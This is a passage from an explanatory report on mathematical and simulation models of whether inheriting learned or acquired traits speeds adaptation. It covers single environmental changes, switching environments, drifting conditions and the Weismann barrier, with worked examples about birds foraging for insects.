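The right-hand side is the fraction of the remaining gap that selection alone eventually removes each generation. In the example this threshold is about 0.078, so learning at 0.10 is only slightly above it. Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning above this threshold also has the shorter expected adaptation time, provided the target for remaining regret is strict enough.

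Learning at ℓ = 0.05 does not meet the condition. Its long-run rate is about 0.103, below the rate of 0.162 for selection alone. The last column of the table shows how long learning at ℓ = 0.05 takes to reach various levels of regret. The times in that column are this report's calculations from Lo and Zhao's equations, and the other times are Lo and Zhao's own.

| Regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning, ℓ = 0.10 | Inherited learning, ℓ = 0.05 |
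|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 23 |
| 5% | 130 | 15 | 30 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 68 |

The slower learners reach each of these levels in less than half the time that selection takes. By generation 46, they have cut their regret to 1 percent of its starting value. Selection alone has by then typically raised the adapted share to only about 4 in 1,000, and regret in the Darwinian population is still at 99 percent of its starting value. The Darwinian population has the higher long-run rate, but it catches up only after about 310 generations, when regret in both populations has fallen to about a hundred-trillionth of its starting value. By then only about one bird in eight million in the Darwinian population is still maladapted, so for practical purposes the early start matters more here than the long-run rate.

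This stops being true if learning is very slow. At ℓ = 0.01, Lo and Zhao's simulations take 223 generations to reach 1 percent, 78 more than with selection alone. Learning at that speed adapts the population slowly but still protects the maladapted lineage from being replaced. In a typical history, the adapted lineage levels off at about 0.6 percent of the population, whereas without learning it would have passed 90 percent. By this report's calculation, inherited learning and selection alone take equally long to reach 1 percent when ℓ is about 0.016. Between that value and 0.078, inherited learning has the lower long-run rate but still reaches 1 percent sooner.

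These limits depend on the size of the change. Suppose the optimum moves from 0.10 to 0.90, with everything else as before. Each bark generation now multiplies the adapted lineage's odds by nine, and the threshold for ℓ rises from 0.078 to about 0.83. Selection alone cuts regret to 1 percent in an average of 7.5 generations. With inherited learning at ℓ = 0.10, the population needs at least 12 generations, even if the insects are under the bark in every generation. The learners are ahead at first, but after a few generations their partial improvement mainly delays their replacement by birds that already behave correctly. (These figures are also this report's own.) In this model, inherited learning saves the most time when the change is modest and adapted individuals are very rare, while selection alone is faster after a drastic change if some individuals are already adapted to it.

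Lo and Zhao also study a third mechanism, in which individuals generate and test variants of their own behaviour before passing on the best one. Populations adapt faster this way than through inherited learning at every value of ℓ.

### What the model assumes

The environment changes only once, so nothing the birds learn becomes harmful later. There is also no mutation, though Lo and Zhao note that it could introduce the right behaviour into a population that lacks it.

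Starting with only two inclinations is a severe restriction too. Brennan and colleagues show that selection among many lineages with fixed behaviour is mathematically the same as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The initial spread of behaviours acts as the prior belief, and each lineage's growth measures how well its behaviour fits what happened. If the spread follows what statisticians call a Beta distribution, with parameters *A* and *B*, the average inclination after *n* generations, *k* of them bark generations, is

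(*A* + *k*)/(*A* + *B* + *n*).

An individual that kept count of past successes could use the same formula. With *A* = 4 and *B* = 6, the average starts at 0.40. After 20 generations, including 12 bark generations, the average is 16/30, or about 0.53, so the population has closed two thirds of the gap without any learning. In Lo and Zhao's two-lineage population, 20 generations would typically raise the adapted share from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. A population with plenty of inherited variety may therefore have much less to gain from inheriting what its members learn.

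Treating the lineages as large makes adaptation by selection easier, because a real population that relied on one rare type could easily lose it before it spread. In a wood with 10,000 birds, the adapted lineage would begin as a single bird. With probability 0.48, that bird would choose the wrong place and leave no young, and the population would again have to wait for a mutation.

The assumption that most favours inherited learning is that it always moves behaviour towards *p*_new. Lo and Zhao specify how far the birds' inclination moves but not how the birds find out what to move it towards. A single generation sees the insects in only one place, and in the new environment that place is the litter 40 percent of the time. Suppose each generation moved its inclination a tenth of the way towards whatever had just worked, which is 1 if the insects were in the bark and 0 if they were in the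 litter. The inclination would average 0.60 in the long run but keep fluctuating around that value. By this report's calculation, the learners' regret would then level off at about a third of its starting value instead of falling towards zero, and only the spread of the rare adapted lineage could remove the rest. With ℓ at 0.05, it would level off at about a sixth.

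## Environments that switch back and forth

If the insects move back after Lo and Zhao's single change, chicks that hatch with their parent's new habit have the wrong one. Paenke, Sendhoff, Rowe and Fernando published a simulation of this case in 2007, and Paenke's thesis gives the full account. In their simulation, inheriting what parents learned helps if each environment lasts long enough but does harm if the environments alternate quickly. At intermediate rates of switching, inheriting part of what parents learned can be worse than inheriting all or none of it.

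### Two environments, two habits

The model follows the outline of an earlier one by Jablonka and colleagues. It has two environments and two phenotypes, each suited to a different environment. In the wood, the insects spend some generations under the bark and others in the leaf litter, and each bird settles on one of two feeding habits for life. The right habit is worth 2 points and the wrong one 1, so a bird with the right habit has twice as many young on average. Unlike in Lo and Zhao's model, birds with the wrong habit can still breed, so a run of bad generations doesn't wipe out a lineage.

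A bird inherits an inclination *x* towards bark, between 0 and 1. Its gap, *d*, is the distance between that inclination and the best one for the current environment, which is 1 when the insects are under the bark and 0 when they are in the litter. Without learning, the bird's chance of settling on the right habit would be 1 − *d*. Learning raises this to

1 − *d*^*n*, with *n* = 1/(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the strength of learning, from 0 to 1. Paenke mostly used strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, which make *n* equal to 2 and 4. A bird born halfway between the two habits then ends up with the right one 75 or 94 percent of the time. A bird born with no inclination at all towards the right habit has a gap of exactly 1 and never learns it at either strength.

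The carry-over, λ, determines where the young start. Both the inclination and the learned chance are measured towards the habit that is currently right. Mutation then shifts the result by a random amount, typically about 0.0001. The population always has 100 members, which reproduce asexually.

### A lineage that switches every generation

Suppose learning has a strength of 0.5, the first bird is born at *x* = 0.5, and the insects change places every generation, starting under the bark. If the young inherit nothing their parents learned, every generation starts at 0.5 and has a 0.75 chance of getting the habit right.

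With full inheritance, the first generation also has a 0.75 chance of acquiring the right habit, and its young hatch with an inclination of 0.75 towards bark. But the insects are now in the litter, so the gap is 0.75. Learning reduces it to 0.75², or 0.5625, which leaves a chance of 0.4375. The third generation inherits an inclination of 0.5625 towards bark and lives on bark again. Learning reduces its gap from 0.4375 to 0.19, so its chance is 0.81. Each later generation's chance is 1 minus the square of the previous generation's.

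| Generation | Insects | Chance with nothing inherited | Chance with everything inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bark | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | litter | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 3 | bark | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | litter | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 5 | bark | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 6 | litter | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 7 | bark | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 8 | litter | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 9 | bark | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 10 | litter | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Over the ten generations, the inheriting lineage gets the habit right 55 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other lineage. It comes to specialize in bark rather than switching between the two habits one generation late, so it is nearly always right in bark generations and nearly always wrong in litter generations. If the insects had started in the litter, the lineage would have specialized in litter.

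This happens because learning in the model, at a strength of 0.5, closes a fraction 1 − *d* of the gap, so a bird that is nearly right closes almost all of what remains, while a bird that is badly wrong barely improves. Each bark generation therefore moves the lineage further towards bark than the next litter generation can move it back. Even a short stable spell causes the same trouble. If the insects stay under the bark for the first three generations, the lineage's chance of being right rises to 0.75, then 0.94, then 0.996. When the insects move to the litter, the chance drops to 0.008, and the lineage needs eight litter generations before it is more likely to be right than wrong.

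These calculations leave out mutation and selection between lineages. Selection would favour birds born near the middle. Over one bark and one litter generation, the product of the expected scores is 1.75 × 1.75, or about 3.1, for a lineage at 0.5, but only 2 for a specialist in either habit. Inherited learning opposes this selection by repeatedly moving birds away from the middle.

### How long an environment has to last

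The change interval, *T*, is the number of generations between switches. In the first experiment, Paenke tried intervals from 1 to 200 generations and carry-overs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 25 runs for each combination. At short intervals, average fitness was highest with a carry-over of 0 and lowest at or near 1. At long intervals, it was highest with a carry-over of 1 and lowest at or near 0. The pattern held for both learning strengths, and whether the switches came at regular or random times.

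Paenke explains the result by how fast the average genotype moves. Inherited learning moves it much faster than mutation does. This helps if the environment then stays the same, because the population reaches the optimum sooner and benefits for longer. But if the environment soon switches back, the population has moved further from the next optimum, and its average distance from the optimum rises.

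The advantage at long intervals is partly due to the very low mutation rate, which Paenke chose to make the effect of inheritance stand out. At 0.0001 per generation, random mutation typically moves a lineage by only about 0.001 in 100 generations. So without inheritance, the population barely changes whether the insects move every year or once a century, and it can't make use of a long stable period. Paenke reports that higher mutation rates produced the same pattern, but weaker.

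The interval at which full inheritance becomes better also depends on the learning rule. Suppose learning closed half of any gap, large or small, as in Lo and Zhao's model with ℓ = 0.5. A bird that inherited nothing, and so was born halfway, would again have a 75 percent chance of being right. With switches every generation, a fully inheriting lineage would settle at a chance of two thirds, which is still worse than inheriting nothing but much better than the 55 percent above. Its chance would rise to 74 percent with three generations between switches and 78 percent with four, so full inheritance would be better from an interval of four generations. In Paenke's simulations, judging by the carry-overs that selection favoured in the second experiment, the changeover came between 10 and 15 generations at a learning strength of 0.5. The direction of the result seems fairly safe for exact reversals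 like these, but the number of generations has little meaning outside the model.

### Why partial inheritance can be worst

Paenke found that, when the environment switched at moderate intervals, a moderate carry-over did worse than either a smaller or a larger one. With a switch every 20 generations and a learning strength of 0.5, average fitness was lowest at a carry-over of about 0.4. This "fitness valley" disappeared at very short and very long intervals. Within the range where it occurred, the worst carry-over moved towards zero as the intervals grew longer.

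Paenke's explanation is geometric. Suppose the population starts halfway between the two optima and inherited learning carries it back and forth as the environment switches. Its gap then swings between 0.5 − *D* and 0.5 + *D*, where *D* is larger if the carry-over is larger or the interval longer. At a learning strength of 0.5, a bird's expected fitness is 2 − *d*², and averaging this over the swing gives

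1.75 − *D*²/3.

A population that stays in the middle averages 1.75, and any swing lowers the average because fitness falls faster as the gap widens. Narrowing the gap from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the chance of the right habit from 0.75 to 0.94, a gain of 0.19, while widening it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the chance to 0.44, a loss of 0.31. A population that spends equal time on both sides of the middle therefore loses more than it gains.

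Average fitness is lowest, at about 1.67, when *D* = 0.5. The population then reaches the optimum just as the environment switches. A faster population arrives early and has the full fitness of 2 until the next switch, which raises the average. Under Paenke's formula, the average returns to 1.75 when the crossing takes three quarters of the interval. A population that crosses faster than this does better than one that stays in the middle.

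At a moderate interval, the population stays in the middle when the carry-over is 0, reaches the optimum just too late when it is intermediate, and arrives with time to spare under full inheritance. When the interval is very short, the population can't complete the crossing even with full inheritance, which is then the worst choice. When the interval is very long, even a small carry-over is enough to complete it. This argument assumes that the population moves at a steady speed, although learning in the model is slow just after a switch and fast later. It explains the shape of the results but can't predict exactly which carry-over does worst.

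Houck and colleagues' mixtures of the two kinds of inheritance did well on problems that never changed. In a switching environment, however, inheriting acquired characters at half strength can combine the drawbacks of both extremes. The population moves away from a middle position between the two environments, but adapts to each one too slowly to benefit before the next switch.

### Whether selection finds the best carry-over

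A programmer can choose λ, but in nature it would have to evolve. Paenke's second experiment therefore gave each individual its own λ, as an extra gene that mutates in steps of about 0.0001. An individual's λ affects where its young start but not how many it has, so selection can act on λ only through the success of later generations.

When the first generation had carry-overs spread evenly between 0 and 1, most of the 100 runs at each interval ended close to the best value. They ended with a small carry-over if the interval was 10 generations or less and with a large one if it was 15 or more.

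When every individual started with a carry-over of 0, large values evolved only if the environment switched at intervals of 25 generations or more. Paenke thinks the fitness valley is the likely reason. Mutation changes the carry-over in small steps, so a population at 0 has to pass through the intermediate values to reach the high ones, and at an interval of about 20 generations those intermediate values give the lowest fitness.

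This is one way a population could fail to evolve the inheritance of acquired characters even though it would benefit from it. But it is a weak explanation for the Weismann barrier, because among the intervals Paenke tried, the two starting conditions led to different outcomes only at 15 and 20 generations. At longer intervals, such inheritance evolved even when the population started without it.

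### Inheritance and the evolution of learning

Paenke's third experiment fixed the carry-over at 0, 0.5 or 1 and let the strength of learning evolve instead. When the environment switched more often than about every 60 generations, populations with full inheritance evolved stronger learning than populations with none, but when it switched less often, they evolved weaker learning. Populations with a carry-over of 0.5 fell in between, closer to those with full inheritance.

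Paenke reasons that strong learning matters more when a population inherits the wrong habit at every switch and has to correct it. In a slowly changing environment, inheritance alone provides much of the adaptation, so better learners have less of an advantage.

Learning carried no penalty in this experiment, and it evolved to be very strong, between 0.86 and 0.98. At a strength of 0.9, a bird born halfway between the habits finds the right one 999 times in 1,000, so inheriting the parent's habit can hardly help. When Paenke let both learning strength and carry-over evolve, strong learning appeared quickly, and carry-over rose only to intermediate values in slowly changing environments. The benefit of inheritance at long intervals therefore depends on learning being limited, because an individual's starting point matters little if it can learn almost anything within one lifetime without penalty.

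### Food and poison

Paenke built the two-state model partly to explain earlier results from a more complicated simulation. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999), in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance*, evolved small neural networks that had to tell food from poison, and varied how much of each network's learning its offspring inherited. Populations that passed on less were more stable when the environment changed, and they adapted better to changing environments, with those that passed on nothing doing best.

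Yamauchi describes in detail the first version of this work, from 1997, which compared only the two extremes. Each of 100 agents starts with 500 units of energy and a neural network whose initial connection strengths come from its genes. The agent meets items, which its network receives as strings of bits, and either eats or discards each one. Eating food adds 10 units of energy, and eating poison removes 10. The agent learns from the result of each meal, and those with the most energy at the end of their lives are most likely to reproduce. In the Lamarckian population, the program copies an agent's learned connection strengths back into its genes before it reproduces. In the Darwinian population, agents learn in the same way but pass on the genes they were born with.

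The rule for telling food from poison stayed the same throughout the first experiment. There were four edible and four poisonous kinds of item, but only two edible kinds and two poisonous kinds were present at any time, and the selection changed every 20 generations. The Lamarckian agents adapted to each new selection almost at once, but their fitness rose and fell with every change for thousands of generations and never improved overall. The Darwinian agents did worse for about the first 1,000 generations, then overtook the Lamarckian ones and kept improving, with smaller and smaller swings in fitness.

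Sasaki and Tokoro then took agents from several points in the run and trained them on all eight kinds. Agents from the later Darwinian generations learned to sort them, while Lamarckian agents from every generation kept making many errors. Yamauchi explains that the Lamarckian agents put into their genes a rule that worked only for the four kinds they had met, overwriting what their ancestors had learned about the others. The Darwinian agents' genes changed too slowly to follow any one selection, so they gradually picked up what was useful in all of them. No item ever changed from food to poison, so inherited learning did harm here simply because each generation passed on what it had learned from only part of the problem.

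The second experiment used only four kinds of item, all of them present, and food and poison changed places every 50 generations. The Lamarckian agents did much worse than in the first experiment. The Darwinian agents made little progress for the first 3,000 generations. Their fitness then swung widely for another 1,700 before settling at a high level, and it ended almost as high as in the first experiment.

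At the start of training, the later Darwinian agents made as many errors in identifying food as their distant ancestors, but they corrected them much faster. Sasaki and Tokoro concluded that the population had evolved a better ability to learn the task rather than to perform it. Yamauchi objects that this distinction is somewhat misleading. No single set of connections can be right under two opposite rules, so the errors at birth can't disappear. In Yamauchi's view, the genes had still taken over some of the learning by providing a starting point from which agents could easily learn either rule.

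This seems to conflict with Paenke's results, in which full inheritance is better at an interval of 50 generations. One likely reason is that a bird in Paenke's first experiment can't evolve to learn better. At a learning strength of 0.5, no inborn inclination gives it an average chance above 0.75 across the two environments, and full inheritance can beat that when switches are rare. Sasaki and Tokoro's networks had thousands of generations to evolve a starting point that made learning easy. Yamauchi suggests another reason. By the time the rule reversed, the Lamarckian agents had inherited strong connections for the old rule, and these needed adjustments too large for the agents to keep up. The bark specialists in the hand calculation have much the same problem.

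The network results also depend heavily on when an experiment ends. If Sasaki and Tokoro had stopped their first experiment after 500 generations, inheriting acquired characters would have looked better, even though the environment had already changed about 25 times.

Mclean (2001), in *Design, Evaluation and Comparison of Evolution and Reinforcement Learning Models*, separately tested simulated agents that learned from reward. What was good or bad for the agents stayed the same or alternated every 25 generations, every 7, or every generation. Lamarckian inheritance was highly effective in stable conditions, and Darwinian inheritance coped better as conditions became less stable. Mclean's explanation, which is close to Yamauchi's, is that with Darwinian inheritance the genes encode what stays true of the environment over many generations, and each agent learns the current details for itself.

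Mclean also built hybrids, including populations with both kinds of agent and networks in which the degree of inheritance could vary between connections. These hybrids adjusted how much they passed on to suit the conditions and did well in environments ranging from stable to unstable. This agrees with Paenke's finding that a suitable carry-over can usually evolve. Unlike a single λ, a separate degree for each connection could let a network pass on what it has learned about the lasting features of its environment while leaving its offspring to learn the changeable ones.

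Later researchers sometimes state these results too broadly. Paenke's study found that the benefit of Lamarckian inheritance disappears when the environment changes rapidly, but *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) first describes it as finding no benefit in dynamic environments. The paper describes the finding correctly later on.

### Scrambled conditions

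In a simulation by Thomsen and Rasmussen, frequent change favoured inheriting acquired characters. Their agents again gathered resources by matching a string of bits, here ten long, to the environment's. Every 100 time steps, each bit in the environment's string had an even chance of flipping. Over 20 runs, the average match was 0.670 for Lamarckian agents, 0.601 for Baldwinian agents (which learn but don't pass on what they learn), and 0.517 for Darwinian agents.

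These Darwinian agents don't learn, and they did hardly better than chance, since a random string matches half the bits on average. The effect of inheritance is the difference between the Lamarckian agents' 0.670 and the Baldwinian agents' 0.601. At birth, Lamarckian agents had an average match of 0.602 and Baldwinian agents 0.506, so the advantage came from a better start and not from more learning afterwards. Part of the advantage may have another source, because Lamarckian agents could also change how often they tried something new and pass that on, while the Baldwinian population could only draw on the rates it started with.

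Each environment lasted only about two or three generations. An agent divides when it has collected 50 units and keeps half of them, so it needs another 25 before it can divide again. At the rates these agents collected units, this took roughly 40 to 50 time steps. In Paenke's simulations, intervals that short favour inheriting no acquired characters.

The two environments change in different ways. When Paenke's environment switches, what the parent learned becomes exactly wrong. When Thomsen and Rasmussen scramble theirs, each bit the parent learned is as likely to be right as wrong, so an agent that inherits those bits is no worse off than one with random bits. Agents born later, before the next scramble, still benefit from what their parents learned, so inheritance is an advantage overall.

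Thomsen and Rasmussen also put 100 agents of each type into one population and let them compete until only one type was left. When all types needed the same resources to reproduce, Lamarckian agents usually won in changing environments. The researchers then required agents with more machinery to have more resources to reproduce, so that a Baldwinian agent needed at least 1.2 times as much as a Darwinian one, and a Lamarckian agent at least 1.2 times as much as a Baldwinian one. The other two types then won where changes were large and frequent, but Lamarckian agents kept an advantage where each change affected only a few bits.

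That went against Thomsen and Rasmussen's expectation that Lamarckian agents would be the fittest in a dynamic environment. The exact boundaries between the winning types are uncertain, because the researchers tested many settings without repeating the simulations enough to average out chance. Still, a 20 percent difference at each step is small for the machinery needed to carry acquired characters back into the genes, which Paenke's comparison leaves out.

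Paenke limits the conclusions of the two-state model to environments that change in cycles, such as day and night or the seasons. In a cycle, the genotype can settle at a point from which learning reaches a good result in every environment in the cycle, and Lamarckian inheritance does harm by moving offspring away from that point. If conditions change quickly without returning to earlier states, no such point exists, and Paenke suggests that Lamarckian inheritance may then help despite the fast change. Paenke expects the results for cycles to hold when rapid cycles occur on top of a slow trend.

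## Environments that drift or fluctuate at random

In the two-state models, what a parent learned was either right for its young or exactly wrong. Many conditions drift instead of reversing. Suppose the insects stay under the bark but settle at a different depth each year, and a bird feeds best if it probes to that depth. The long-run average is 10 mm, but this year the insects are at 13 mm, and the parents learn to probe that deep. Next year's depth will probably lie between 13 mm and the average. Whether the chicks should start at 13 mm depends on how closely one year resembles the next.

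### How much of the parent's habit to copy

Let *x* be the best depth, measured from its long-run average, and let σ² be its variance. The environmental correlation, *a*, is the correlation between one generation's best depth and the next's. It is 0 if successive generations face unrelated conditions and approaches 1 if conditions hardly change. Suppose every parent learns exactly the right depth, *x*ₜ, and its chicks start at a fraction *c* of it. Both depths have variance σ² and their product averages *a*σ², so the chicks' mean squared error is

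E[(*x*ₜ₊₁ − *cx*ₜ)²] = (1 − 2*ac* + *c*²)σ².

The error is 2(1 − *a*)σ² for chicks that copy the parent in full (*c* = 1) and σ² for chicks that ignore the parent and start at the long-run average (*c* = 0). It is smallest at *c* = *a*, where it is (1 − *a*²)σ². The table gives all three errors as multiples of σ².

| Environmental correlation | Copy in full | Start at the average | Copy a fraction *a* |
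|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Full copying beats starting at the average only if *a* is above one half. Copying the best fraction never does worse than either, and any positive fraction below 2*a* beats starting at the average. If *a* is negative, shallow years tend to follow deep ones. The best fraction is then negative too, so the chicks should start on the opposite side of the average from their parents.

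This seems to contradict Paenke's finding that partial inheritance can be worse than all or none. One difference is that Paenke's conditions reverse at intervals. Another is that the rest of the chick's starting point here comes from the long-run average, which the population must already have in its genes. Under the carry-over formula, it comes from what the parent inherited, which still contains traces of older conditions.

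Colicchio and Herman (2020), in *Empirical patterns of environmental variation favor adaptive transgenerational plasticity*, applied the same copying rule to plants that live for one summer, using 120 years of weather records from 481,631 sites across the United States. For each site, they looked for the copying fraction that would have given the highest long-run growth. The correlation between one year and the next averaged 0.04 for rainfall, −0.01 for spring temperature and 0.24 for summer temperature. The best fraction was most often 0.1 for rainfall and 0.3 for temperature from one summer to the next.

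For rainfall, the best fraction was positive at 65 percent of sites and negative at 28 percent. Much of that difference between sites could be chance. Even if rainfall in successive years were unrelated, correlations measured over 120 years would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is what Colicchio and Herman report between sites. The summer figure is harder to explain by chance, but part of it comes from the warming trend. The average falls to 0.17 when they remove linear trends.

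At a correlation of 0.24, copying the best fraction cuts the mean squared error by only about 6 percent, while full copying raises it by half. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* suggests that such low correlations may be why parents' conditions usually have weak effects on how well their offspring are prepared. A year is the right interval only for organisms that live for a year, since bacteria can pass through many generations before the weather changes.

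The copying rule leaves out selection. Birds that happen to probe to nearly the right depth have more young, which moves the population towards the current optimum even if no bird learns anything. The rule also assumes that parents know the right depth exactly.

### Rivoire and Leibler's model

Rivoire and Leibler's model includes selection and lets parents be wrong. Each individual in a large asexual population inherits a genotype γ, such as an inborn probing depth, and develops a phenotype φ, the depth to which it actually probes. It passes on a genotype γ′, which may differ from the one it received:

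φ = θγ + ρ*y* + developmental noise

γ′ = *u*γ + *w*φ + *kz* + mutation

Here *y* and *z* are cues (noisy readings of the current optimum), and the other letters are weights. *w* measures feedback from the phenotype to the transmitted genotype, and *k* measures how strongly the environment changes that genotype directly. (Rivoire and Leibler write λ for *u*, which is not the carry-over.) If *u* = 1 − *w* and there are no cues, the second equation is the carry-over formula with carry-over *w*, plus mutation. But the phenotype need not be better than the genotype it came from.

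In each generation, the optimum keeps a fraction *a* of its distance from the average and receives a random shock. A bird's expected number of young falls along a bell curve as its phenotype moves away from the optimum. In the units used below, a bird 1 unit from the optimum has 61 percent as many young as a bird at the optimum, and a bird 2 units away has 14 percent as many. In these units, the variance σ² measures how large the fluctuations are compared with the errors that birds can tolerate.

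Rivoire and Leibler rank the possible schemes by their long-run growth rates. A population with a higher rate eventually outgrows one with a lower rate, because the expected difference between the logarithms of their sizes grows in proportion to time, while random variation in that difference grows only with the square root of time.

The difference may take many generations to show. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023) estimate in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* that long-run growth outweighs random fluctuations after about (*s*/Λ)² generations, where Λ is the long-run growth rate and *s* is the standard deviation of log growth per generation. If Λ is 0.05 and *s* is 0.5, that takes about 100 generations, and a small population could die out before then.

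In the simplest version of the model, the phenotype equals the genotype. If the genotypes have mean *m* and variance *V*, log growth in one generation is

*r* − ½ log(1 + *V*) − (*m* − *x*)²/(2(1 + *V*)),

where *r* is the log growth of a population in which every individual is perfectly adapted. The term with the logarithm is the loss from stabilising selection, which removes individuals at the extremes even when the average is right. The last term is the loss from lag, because the average trails behind the moving optimum.

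More variation increases the loss from stabilising selection but reduces the loss from lag, because some individuals have the right value by luck and selection can shift the average. In each generation, the average moves a fraction *V*/(1 + *V*) of the way to the current optimum. With *V* = 1, the population loses 0.35 per generation to stabilising selection, and its average moves halfway. Selection then moves the average, without any learning by the birds, just as a lineage of perfect learners with a carry-over of one half would move.

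### Where random variation should enter

Rivoire and Leibler first removed the cues and the feedback from their model, leaving two sources of variation: mutation, which changes what an individual passes on, and developmental noise, which changes only the individual's own phenotype. They then calculated how much of each gives the highest long-run growth rate.

| Environmental correlation | Variance of the optimum | Best source of variation |
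|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1 | None |
| Below 1/3 | Above 1 | Developmental noise |
| Above 1/3 | Below 2(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*) | None |
| Above 1/3 | From there up to ¼((1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*))² | Mutation |
| Above 1/3 | Above that | Both |

All the boundaries meet at *a* = 1/3 and σ² = 1. If the fluctuations are small compared with what individuals can tolerate, a uniform population that never changes does best. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, variation helps only if σ² is above about 0.22, and developmental noise helps only if σ² is above about 20.

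Even variation that offspring don't inherit spreads a population's risk, as mixed choices did for the lineages in Brennan and Lo's model. Lacoste and colleagues give the example of bacteria that survive antibiotics only when dormant. In each generation without antibiotics, a growing cell divides in two, while a dormant cell survives without dividing. If antibiotics arrive in a tenth of generations, the population grows fastest in the long run with a fifth of its cells dormant.

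When successive environments are unrelated, inheriting acquired characters adds no benefit. Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* for organisms that choose among a few distinct phenotypes. In such environments, the optimal probability of adopting each phenotype does not depend on the parent's phenotype.

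With σ² = 4, a uniform population loses 2.0 per generation in log growth. The best amount of developmental noise cuts this loss to 1.19, whatever the environmental correlation. If the correlation is 0.8, the best amount of mutation cuts the loss to about 0.79, because the population's average can follow the optimum.

The threshold of one third is lower than the one half that full copying requires, and Rivoire and Leibler's equations show why. Suppose selection moves the average a fraction *h* of the way to the current optimum in each generation. The mean squared lag is then

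2(1 − *a*)σ²/((2 − *h*)(1 − *a*(1 − *h*))),

which is less than σ² only if *a* is above 1/(3 − *h*). A population that moves all the way needs a correlation above one half, but one that moves slowly needs only a little more than one third. The slow population averages over many past generations, so a single unusual year doesn't throw it far off.

Selection can follow the environment in this way only if offspring resemble their parents closely enough. Mattingly (2026), in *Speed-response trade-off in non-genetic adaptation of a continuous phenotype*, models cells that pass on part of a trait that makes them divide faster. When the parent–offspring correlation is below one half, selection lowers the trait's average. Fitter cells divide more often, but each division replaces a fit cell with two daughters that each keep, on average, less than half of its advantage. This threshold is unrelated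 to the one for full copying, which concerns how closely successive environments resemble each other.

### When a barrier pays

Rivoire and Leibler's next version tests the Weismann barrier. An individual develops with some unavoidable noise, and it can pass on any mixture of its inherited genotype, its phenotype and fresh mutation. Here too the individuals don't learn. A bird born to probe to 10 mm might end up probing to 11 mm because its beak grew a little longer. The question is whether its chicks should inherit the 10 or the 11.

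Passing on the 11 can help because, if the insects are at 12 mm, birds whose beaks happened to grow long have more young than birds whose beaks stayed short. When developmental noise has a variance of 1, the parents' average phenotype, weighted by how many young they have, lies halfway between their genotype and the current optimum. Feedback from phenotype to genotype lets the next generation start from this better average.

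But offspring also inherit any noise that selection didn't remove. With full feedback, this adds a variance of one half to the genotypes each generation.

Rivoire and Leibler found that the best amount of feedback falls to zero in two limits, when successive environments are unrelated and when the environment is constant. In the first, the best weight on the inherited genotype also falls to zero, so parents should pass on nothing about themselves, which is hardly a germline barrier. Only the second limit, with a correlation near 1 and very small fluctuations, gave something like Weismann's scheme, in which offspring inherit the parent's genotype and nothing of its phenotype. Rivoire and Leibler suggest that a barrier is useful for traits under unchanging demands, such as those that depend on "housekeeping" genes, which maintain a cell's basic functions.

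The equations give the sizes of these effects. In a constant environment with a noise variance of 1, a population with a perfect barrier and no mutation loses 0.35 in log growth rate per generation, all of it to developmental noise. A population in which offspring inherit only the parent's phenotype loses 0.48, so the population with the barrier grows about 14 percent more per generation. If the optimum instead fluctuates with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the population that passes on its phenotype loses 0.80, while the best possible population with a barrier loses about 0.87. The population that passes on its phenotype then grows about 7 percent more per generation.

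Inheriting acquired characters does best in the switching models when conditions last a long time, but it does not help in Rivoire and Leibler's constant environment, because parents acquire different things in the two kinds of model. Paenke's birds learn, so their phenotype is on average closer to the optimum than their genotype. After each switch, they catch up with the new conditions sooner if their young inherit what they learned. In Rivoire and Leibler's model, the population has had unlimited time to adapt and the genotype is already at the optimum. Any difference between a parent's phenotype and its genotype is therefore an error, and feedback would only copy it into the next generation.

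Kuijper and Hoyle (2015), in *When to rely on maternal effects and when on phenotypic plasticity?*, found both results in a single model. In the model, a multiple of the mother's phenotype is added to her offspring's, and this multiple, called the maternal effect, can evolve. After a sudden large shift in the optimum, the maternal effect became positive and stayed positive for hundreds of generations. Mothers that survived the shift were closer to the new optimum than other individuals, so offspring benefited from resembling them. Populations with maternal effects recovered tens of generations sooner than populations that relied on genes alone.

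Once the population had settled at the new optimum, the maternal effect became slightly negative. A mother with an unusually high value probably has genes for high values, which her young inherit. A negative maternal effect subtracts a little of her phenotype from theirs, which cancels part of this inheritance and keeps them nearer the middle. *The Evolution of Multivariate Maternal Effects* also found that negative effects evolved when the environment didn't change, and that in changing environments the sign of the effect followed the correlation between the mother's conditions and her offspring's.

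This is better evidence for a barrier than Paenke's fitness valley, which explains only why a population might fail to evolve a kind of inheritance that would help it. Here selection removes the feedback because the feedback is harmful. But the argument covers only traits whose optimum hardly moves, whereas mammals reset chemical marks across most of the genome. Selection on such traits could explain this general barrier if building a separate barrier for each trait is too difficult, though the model doesn't include that difficulty.

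Kuijper and Hoyle also found that maternal effects depend on the strength of selection. When selection was weak, maternal effects stayed close to zero even in slowly changing environments, because mothers with very different phenotypes survived and a mother's phenotype therefore contained little information about the optimum. When selection was strong and offspring couldn't adjust to their own conditions, large positive effects evolved in slowly changing environments and large negative ones in rapidly changing environments. The copying rule doesn't account for the strength of selection because it is based on the assumption that every parent is at the optimum.

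Xue and Leibler propose in *Evolutionary learning of adaptation to varying environments through a transgenerational feedback* that each parent's phenotype becomes somewhat more common among its offspring. Over many generations, a lineage's mix of phenotypes could then come to match the long-term statistics of the environment.

### Where to put a cue

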